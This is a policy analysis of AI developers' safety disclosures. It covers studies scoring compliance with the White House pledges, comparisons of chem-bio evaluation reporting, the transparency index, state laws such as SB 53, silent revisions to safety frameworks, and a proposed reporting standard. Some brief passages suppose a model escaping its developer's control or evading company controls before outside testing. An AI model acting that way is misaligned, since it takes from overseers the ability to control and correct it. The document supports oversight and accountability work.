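*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what all 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

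Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Many disagreements came from the vague wording of the pledges. For example, companies had promised to "advance privacy", but nobody had said what would count as doing so.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. The average was about 53%.

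Scores varied even more between commitments than between companies. Companies averaged 92% on marking sound and images as AI-generated, but half the companies didn't make models that produce either and mostly got the points automatically. The average was 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and only 17% on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Companies did best at public reporting where disclosure also helped to sell the product. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives, and all but Apple listed inappropriate uses. OpenAI scored highest overall but missed the points for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk named in the pledge.

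The scores don't show that the pledges changed what companies did. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged less than 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the pledges better. The same selection problem affected studies of the 33/50 programme. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did to meet it, partly to show whether they would have done the same without it.

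### Why a low score can mean good security

Wang and colleagues used published evidence to score all eight commitments that companies made to the White House, but only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. For example, companies promised to protect their model weights, but not to describe how.

The average of 17% reflects how little the public can verify, not how easily a thief could steal a model. A company that guards its weights closely but discloses nothing gets no point, while a company with weaker security earns one by publishing a page explaining that only certain staff can access the weights.

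Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full description of a company's defences would help an attacker. But each of the three points for weight security went to at least one company, so the others could probably publish something similar without much danger.

Scores based on public evidence can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation.

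Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first pledges, described a similar problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told the publication that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For instance, companies had promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, but the wording was so loose that a scheme could exclude many flaws in the models themselves and still arguably comply. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran schemes that excluded jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

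Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that even when companies claimed to have done thorough red-teaming, outsiders didn't know what the companies had tested for or found. A yes-or-no score for publishing safety evaluations doesn't show whether the evaluations are informative. Judging that requires reading the model reports closely.

### Three model reports compared with STREAM

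The STREAM standard for chemical and biological benchmarks gives readers a checklist for doing this. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It covers the details of each test, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, whether they disagreed about them, and how well they expect models to perform in the near future. A report partly satisfies a criterion if it gives the minimum information and fully satisfies it if it gives most of the further details the standard lists.

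Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the results should make the industry's reporting look better than it is. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing them. The standard was published after the reports, so the companies couldn't have been following it.

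Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven.

That combines the best parts of all three reports, and each one did worse by itself. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Each company also left out things that another had included. For example, all three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems with laboratory procedures, but only Google DeepMind gave the margin of error for its score, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human score for comparison.

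The seven criteria that nobody met included three that matter a great deal to a reader:

- **An example question.** Anthropic reported results from a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without an example, a reader can't tell whether the questions asked for textbook facts or for the kind of planning an attacker would need.
- **A full account of elicitation.** Without one, a reader can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability.
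- **The results that would have changed the developer's mind.** A developer that hasn't said in advance what would count as dangerous can explain away almost any score. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't say how the results would combine into a different conclusion. OpenAI had set thresholds internally.

Developers may have had good reasons for some of these omissions. A sample question could help an attacker or end up in the training data of later models, which would then score higher without being more capable. Reed and colleagues think a single question with the sensitive parts blacked out would avoid most of the danger. The third omission is harder to excuse, because a threshold doesn't reveal how to make anything.

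### How a choice of format hid an improvement

OpenAI's report on o3 included an accurate but misleading figure. It gave o3 a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the earlier model o1, so a reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at solving virology problems.

OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. With five statements to choose from, a model that guesses will pick the single correct one 20% of the time. If any number of the statements may be correct, it will guess the full set only about 3% of the time. In the easier format, a model also gets full marks if it recognises one right answer and knows nothing about the rest, so scores may not reveal differences between models.

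SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format:

| Format | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% | None |
| Find every correct answer | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

In the harder format, o3 answered about a quarter more questions correctly than o1. OpenAI's figures had given no hint of this.

There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the easier format to hide the improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, and OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. The report named the format, and it clearly explained how OpenAI had made another test harder than the original. But a reader who didn't already know the virology test well couldn't tell that the format mattered.

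Google DeepMind's results were hard to interpret for a different reason. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and showed that it was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores on the same six tests. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder format of the test. Even so, performing about as well as human experts is a much more important result than beating an earlier model, and the report didn't include the expert scores that would have shown it.

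### A transparency index that rose and fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than safety tests. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 indicators, including where their training data came from, how much computing power they used and how people use their models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report the latest of its three editions:

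| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Both the rise and the fall are somewhat misleading. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to send them reports. Much of the improvement came from facts that companies first published in those reports. Some of these facts were harmless to reveal, such as that a company had not paid people to create training data.

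In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Without those companies, the average would have been about 49, around eight points higher.

Some companies became less open, though. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Among the six companies scored in every edition, these two fell from first and second in 2023 to the bottom two places in 2025.

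The five largest developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can satisfy nearly all the indicators and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may ask more questions than ordinary users do.

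Companies disclosed more about capability evaluations than the index's average score suggests. They usually published evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but seldom described their methods well enough for an outsider to repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. If a model has already seen the questions, its score may be a poor guide to how it would handle a new problem.

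### Missing and late reports

Studies of model reports leave out models without one. Reed and colleagues had to exclude some developers whose flagship model had no published report, or had one with too little about chemical and biological tests to compare. Short reports tend to omit safety before other topics. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards, found that more than 90% covered technical topics, but often fewer than half covered a given safety topic.

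The largest count of missing reports comes from China. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express reported in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* that only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model. Of those 31, only nine had one by the day of release.

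The 857 releases must include many models that nobody would expect to be dangerous, so the percentage exaggerates the problem. But SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests for all three of the main dangers, which it listed as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The companies may have run such tests privately. Only one of the nine, Z.ai, was an original Seoul signatory, so most of these companies weren't breaking a promise. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, several of which have published reports with major releases.

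Reports are also scarce for AI agents, which can browse the web, fill in forms and carry out other tasks by themselves. Researchers led by Leon Staufer at the University of Cambridge examined 30 well-known agents using information up to the end of 2025. Only four had their own system card, according to IBTimes Singapore's *Most AI Agents Skip Safety Reports*. Many developers relied on tests of the underlying language model. Staufer objects that an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning, which those tests don't cover. A company could therefore publish an excellent model report and tell the public little about the agent it sells.

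A report can be late even if it appears on the day of release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. During that period, a dangerous model could do harm before any outsider had assessed the risk, for example if it tried to evade the company's controls.

### Whether reporting had improved by 2026

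Nobody seems to have repeated Wang and colleagues' scoring or the STREAM comparison with models from 2026, so there is no like-for-like measure of progress. The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Its findings on the Seoul and Hiroshima schemes line up closely with the experts' grades for how well the companies assessed risk:

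| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a safety framework | Filed a Hiroshima report | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | D− |
| Mistral, Z.ai | Yes | No | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | No | No | No | F |

Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework more than a year after the Seoul deadline. Neither appears to have faced any consequence beyond a low grade. Under the Walker guidelines for private equity, a trade association could at least expel members.

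The grades partly measure disclosure, for the same reason Wang and colleagues' scores do. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that reveals little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Its separate grade for sharing information is a less useful guide to reporting, because it also depends on whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

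The experts found some improvement. Meta had carried out more internal and external evaluations than before, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI documented how they had tried to draw out their models' abilities, including by testing versions without the usual safeguards. This documentation begins to address one of the gaps that Reed and colleagues had found a year earlier. They had the impression in 2025 that model reports were becoming more detailed.

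No company had run a human uplift study on the flagship model that the experts assessed, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods, and cited analyses that found a decline in the quality of reporting. xAI didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for this edition, though it had for every earlier one.

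The leading developers therefore probably publish more about their evaluations than they did in 2023, but readers still can't check much of it, and several other developers publish almost nothing. It's also doubtful how much of the improvement came from the pledges, because Meta, xAI and the three leaders all expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the European Union and some American states approached.

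## Whether laws and political pressure have changed AI developers' reporting

Some of the regulation that AI developers were threatened with is now law. Three American states have passed laws on how the largest developers report their models' dangers, and the European Union backs its voluntary code with a binding law. The White House has instead asked developers to regulate themselves. Only California's law was in force for most of 2026, so there is still little evidence of what legal requirements add to voluntary disclosure.

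### What three states require

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The legislature gave its reasons in the law's text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reprints. It acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It gave no figures, but this finding agrees with the comparison of three model reports from spring 2025. New York's legislators later adopted almost the same wording.

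SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and is mainly about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In such an incident, the model might give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

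A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a new or substantially changed model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of that risk, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can include these summaries in its usual model report. A smaller developer has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, even if its model is just as dangerous.

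The word "summaries" leaves developers a lot of freedom. The law doesn't require margins of error, human scores for comparison or an account of elicitation, and it only encourages developers to match the industry's best practice. Developers have to summarise only the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, so a worrying result from another test can go unpublished. However, the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that left out the worst result might break this rule, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

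Developers may redact trade secrets and details that could threaten security. They must describe and justify these redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years, which would help a later investigator see what was removed.

SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public can't read these summaries because the law exempts them from California's public records act.

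New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027 and requires the same evaluation summaries. Its text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules and consider requiring developers to publish more. In principle, that office could prescribe a common format for evaluation results without another law.

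Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A version of the law from before the governor signed it (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) would give the auditor access to unredacted documents and make the developer publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The auditor would check whether the developer had complied with the law, including following its own framework. The auditor wouldn't have to test the model, so a developer that faithfully ran a poor test could pass.

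| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| What large developers must publish about evaluations | Summaries of risk assessments and results with each release | The same | The same, plus audit findings |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
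| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

These laws mostly require what the leading developers already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that modest state proposals that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. If the US securities laws are a guide, they should have little effect on developers that already publish detailed reports and more on those that publish little.

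### Europe's voluntary code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must still comply with the EU's AI Act, which carries fines of up to 3% of turnover. Signing is therefore mostly a choice about how to comply.

Louis Yiven Zhu explains in *Silent Revision* (2026) that signatories must keep a safety framework, review it at least every twelve months, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. They also report to the Office on how they evaluated each model, but they have to publish at most a summary of that report. European officials may therefore know much more about a model than the public does.

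### How large a fine would have to be

Take again the developer whose bad test result would cost it $10 million in sales, whether it publishes the result or a regulator finds it. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, the developer saves money on average by hiding the result unless the chance of discovery, p, is very high. The two choices cost the same when

p × ($10 million + $1 million) = $10 million

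p = 10/11 ≈ 91%

The same calculation gives very different answers for the other penalties:

| Maximum fine | Chance of discovery needed to make publishing cheaper |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois) | 91% |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | 77% |
| $15 million (3% of a $500 million turnover) | 40% |
| $300 million (3% of a $10 billion turnover) | 3% |

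No regulator is likely to find nine out of ten hidden results, so the state fines look too small to work by themselves. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the state's legislature originally passed maximum penalties of $10 million and then $30 million. Those penalties would have lowered the necessary chance of discovery to 50% and 25%, respectively.

This probably understates the deterrent a little. A court might count several violations, and a developer caught hiding a result would also lose the trust of customers and officials. Illinois's auditors should raise the chance of discovery, at least for results that the developer's framework covers.

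### Changes that readers can't see

The states' rules depend heavily on each developer's safety framework, which the developer can rewrite. If a developer drops a test from its framework, California's law no longer clearly requires it to summarise that test's results. Readers therefore need to know when a framework changes, which Zhu set out to measure.

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and any explanations the developers had published for their revisions. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether the newer version kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added each of 710 commitments. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how binding the commitment was, what the developer would disclose, or what a result would lead to.

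For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an explanation, and those eight contained 392 material changes:

| How the developer treated the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly announced it | 140 | 36% |
| Partly announced it | 134 | 34% |
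| Didn't mention it | 118 | 30% |

A developer might announce a change only partly, by saying that its procedural commitments had changed but not how. If such partial announcements count as silent, 64% of material changes were silent, compared with 30% if they count as announced.

Google DeepMind, for instance, used to have a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates", which makes the threshold much harder to check. When the company announced that version, it described the capability levels as "sharpened". In its early framework, OpenAI promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access. The next version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned this change.

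Across all twelve revisions, the frameworks weakened or dropped many existing commitments but also added new ones. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) were weakened, removed or moved out. The revisions also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in a single Meta revision. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share weakened, removed or moved out falls to about 48%.

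Developers were also less open about changes that made them look worse. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the staff who write changelogs may just prefer to describe additions.

### How far to trust the figures

Zhu had a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, make the first pass at sorting all 710 commitments. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of its decisions and accepted the rest after checking 45 of them. The same model then repeated the work three times, and new copies of it recoded the disputed cases without seeing the earlier answers.

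Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. Their agreement was only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced a change, partly announced it or kept silent (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion. Most disagreements were about whether an announcement was clear or partial.

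The headline rates changed little, however. In that sample, the strict rate was 52% with one model and 55% with the other, compared with Zhu's 58%, and both models classified most changes as weakenings. The 64% figure is best read as "more than half".

The bigger worry is that Zhu was the only human coder and had also written the coding rules. All the AI coders were Anthropic models, and Anthropic's own framework was in the study. The results weren't especially flattering to Anthropic, but a second human coder would make them more convincing.

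### Why a duty to justify changes isn't enough

Under SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework has changed. Neither requires the developer to list every change.

Suppose a developer loosens eight of its forty commitments and explains that it has "updated its testing requirements in light of experience". That gives a reason for the revision and might well satisfy the law, but readers would have to compare the two versions of the framework line by line to find the eight changes. A justification can be honest and still leave out most of what changed, because it covers the framework as a whole.

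Zhu proposes requiring developers either to list each material change and its direction or to publish a redline, which marks every difference between two versions. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions. Zhu traced one in full and found that it showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written explanations left two unclear or unmentioned. But Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent on the strict count.

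Redlines don't distinguish trivial changes, such as a corrected comma, from important ones, such as a deleted safety test. Neither remedy helps if readers don't know there is a new version. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without giving it a new version number, and two of these involved material changes.

### California's first year

SB 53 has produced some new documents. Anthropic first issued a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. Zhu notes that the framework follows the law's wording on justifications almost exactly and adds a changelog, which the law doesn't require. However, Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

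Developers' explanations of their revisions don't seem to have become clearer. On the strict count, developers didn't mention 60% of material changes in the three explained revisions before January 2026, and 67% in the five after it. The two groups include different companies and are far too small to show that the law made things worse.

xAI revised its framework in June 2026. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no published explanation of any kind. If SB 53 applied to the company and the revision was material in the law's sense, a justification should have appeared within 30 days. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of a violation, and the law leaves "material modification" undefined, so a court might set a higher bar than Zhu did.

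In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". Before 2026, such an allegation would mainly have embarrassed the company, but under SB 53 a large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework.

In late September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of an investigation into cybersecurity incidents, including one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The announcement doesn't accuse OpenAI of violating SB 53. Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). This attention may make developers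 more careful, but it concerns their models' actions more than their reporting of test results.

Outsiders have had little other information because developers report safety incidents to the state in confidence. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised information about these incidents. The report may show how many incidents there were, but not how well developers summarised their evaluations.

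### Washington's voluntary route

The federal government has taken a different approach, in which developers tell officials more but don't have to tell the public anything. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that developers can volunteer to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release. The order also provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) adds that the order expressly gives the government no power to require developers to get a licence or approval.

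In September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump because the administration had not published the framework for these reviews. The letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), has signatories from across the political spectrum, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but wanted to know the standards and how the process worked. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones, and that Congress needed to see it before writing a law.

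Secret reviews could still make models safer, and classified tests are harder for a developer to prepare for. But such reviews resemble the SEC's supervision of investment banks before 2008, when officials saw warning signs that investors didn't. If the reviewers miss something or decide not to act, nobody outside can point it out.

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four commitments:

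1. Each company will have internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee all this and receive the auditors' reports.

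None of the four commits a company to publish anything. In that respect the accord is weaker than the 2023 White House pledges, which included public reports. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 pledges but are not among the six companies in the accord. The six also haven't agreed on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and those meetings could eventually produce a common format for reporting evaluations. They also agreed that turning the commitments into laws or regulations might one day make sense, but they set no date or condition for it.

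The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, but only the roadmap is clearly meant for the public.

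### When breaking a pledge breaks the law

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it contains no penalties. But American consumer-protection law prohibits companies from deceiving their customers, and breaking a public promise can count as deception. If a developer tells customers that an independent auditor checks its safety controls but never hires one, it has misled anyone who chose its product partly for that reason, and a regulator could sue it without needing a law about AI. A Cato Institute article suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce the accord by punishing companies that break it.

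States have similar powers. California prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to a list published by the California Department of Justice. If a court counted each of 10,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the total could reach $25 million, far more than the penalty for a single violation of SB 53. New York expanded its attorney general's powers over deceptive practices in 2026, according to the New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026).

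A promise has to be definite for this to work. Anyone can find out whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but it is much harder to prove that its controls aren't "robust", since nobody has defined the word, as the Cato Institute's article also notes. Consumer law is also less useful against a company that never promised anything. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less, which would leave the public with less information.

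Federal enforcement would also depend on an administration that wants the accord to succeed. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force responsible for AI policy. He should therefore know what the companies promised, but may not want to announce that one has broken its word. The Cato Institute's article raises the opposite danger, that an administration with no clear limits on its powers could punish companies it dislikes.

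SB 53 avoids some of these problems by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a breach is a violation even if it misled no customer. The requirement also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

### How credible the threat of a federal law is

By December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to consider, none of which had become law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised it. Transformer reported on the other two in December. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and a draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

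Pressure from the states is more convincing, because they have already carried out their threats. New York completed its law even though the White House had issued an order to discourage state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general has urged Congress to regulate large AI developers. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, released in September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) described their three laws as the strongest in the country "so far". They also asked developers to agree among themselves to limit the pace of AI development, because they expected government to move too slowly.

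President Trump, however, has resisted new safety rules for AI and praised the companies' "self-policing". If he vetoed a law, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests that the accord moved in the opposite direction from the June order, towards lighter regulation. The administration could still change its mind. Its task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, and another serious incident could make a law more popular.

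A strict federal disclosure law therefore looks possible but unlikely in the near term. The bargaining models predict that companies in this position will make modest concessions. The accord fits that prediction, since the companies accepted audits but kept control over what the public learns. But it isn't strong evidence for the models, because there is no sign that the White House pressed for public reports.

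Some companies may welcome a federal law. According to Pillsbury (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft from June would have temporarily overridden certain state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If developers expect Congress to replace the state laws with something weaker, the prospect of federal legislation gives them little reason to publish more now.

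## How a threat-backed standard for AI capability evaluations could work

Congress seems unlikely to pass a strict disclosure law soon, so AI developers will probably write most of the first common standard for reporting capability evaluations. They could copy parts of it from securities disclosure, but other parts need a new design because a test for a dangerous ability differs from a profit figure in important ways.

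### What AI could borrow from securities disclosure

AI developers have no common format for reporting test results, as listed companies do for earnings. *Evaluation Cards* collected more than 100,000 published results on benchmarks of all kinds, covering 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the scores, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a score, outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and developers gave none. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

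A fixed reporting date would also help. A listed company has to file its annual report whether or not it had a good year. Something similar has already worked on a small scale in AI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It covered the same four weeks at all four companies, so none of them could choose a favorable period.

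Outside audits and liability for false statements may matter more than the format or the date. Daines and Jones found value in the penalties of the 1934 Act but not in any of its new disclosure items. A developer's summary of its tests would be more believable if an outsider had checked it and the developer could be penalized for lying.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Bad financial news usually lowers a company's share price, but news of a dangerous ability might raise it, because a model that can troubleshoot virology experiments is also useful to drug companies. Developers therefore have less reason to fear investors' suspicion, and someone other than investors has to be responsible for responding to what developers report.

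The people most at risk may never have dealt with the developer, so a public body would have to read the reports on their behalf.

Some results would also be dangerous to publish, such as a full account of a biological weapons evaluation, so officials need to see results that the public can't.

Methods for testing AI are also immature. Anthropic warned in November 2026 that results can change with details such as how testers arrange the answer options, according to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A cybersecurity blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated, meaning that its models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart. Even if an auditor confirmed that a developer had reported such a score accurately, the score would mean little.

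The hardest problem is that a developer can avoid bad news by not running the test. A company can't easily avoid knowing whether it made a profit. Suppose a test costs $0.2 million to run, a good result adds $1 million in sales, and a bad result costs $10 million once the developer publishes it. The developer thinks a bad result is 20% likely. If it has to publish whatever it finds, the average gain from running the test is

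0.8 × $1 million − 0.2 × $10 million − $0.2 million = −$1.4 million

If it had to publish every result, this developer would therefore not test at all. California's SB 53 has this weakness because it covers only the assessments a developer carries out under its own framework. One solution is to treat a model with no test result as if it had failed. If the restrictions on a failed model also cost $10 million, skipping the test would cost the developer $10 million for certain, so it would run the test.

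### What each report would contain

The standard could start from the STREAM checklist and add a list of tests that every large developer has to run. Each developer's report would give a result for every test or state that the developer didn't run it. In Dye's model, firms can withhold bad news because outsiders can't tell them from firms that have no news. Requiring an entry for each test would let readers tell the two apart.

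Developers would also register each test before running it, along with the score that would count as dangerous. They would then report every run, including those that went badly or that staff thought too rough to publish. Otherwise a developer could run a test five times in slightly different ways and publish only the most reassuring score.

The template should also record whether testers asked single questions or held long conversations. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends long conversations because a model that responds well to the first message may respond badly by the fifth. Anthropic also recommends checking automated graders against human experts.

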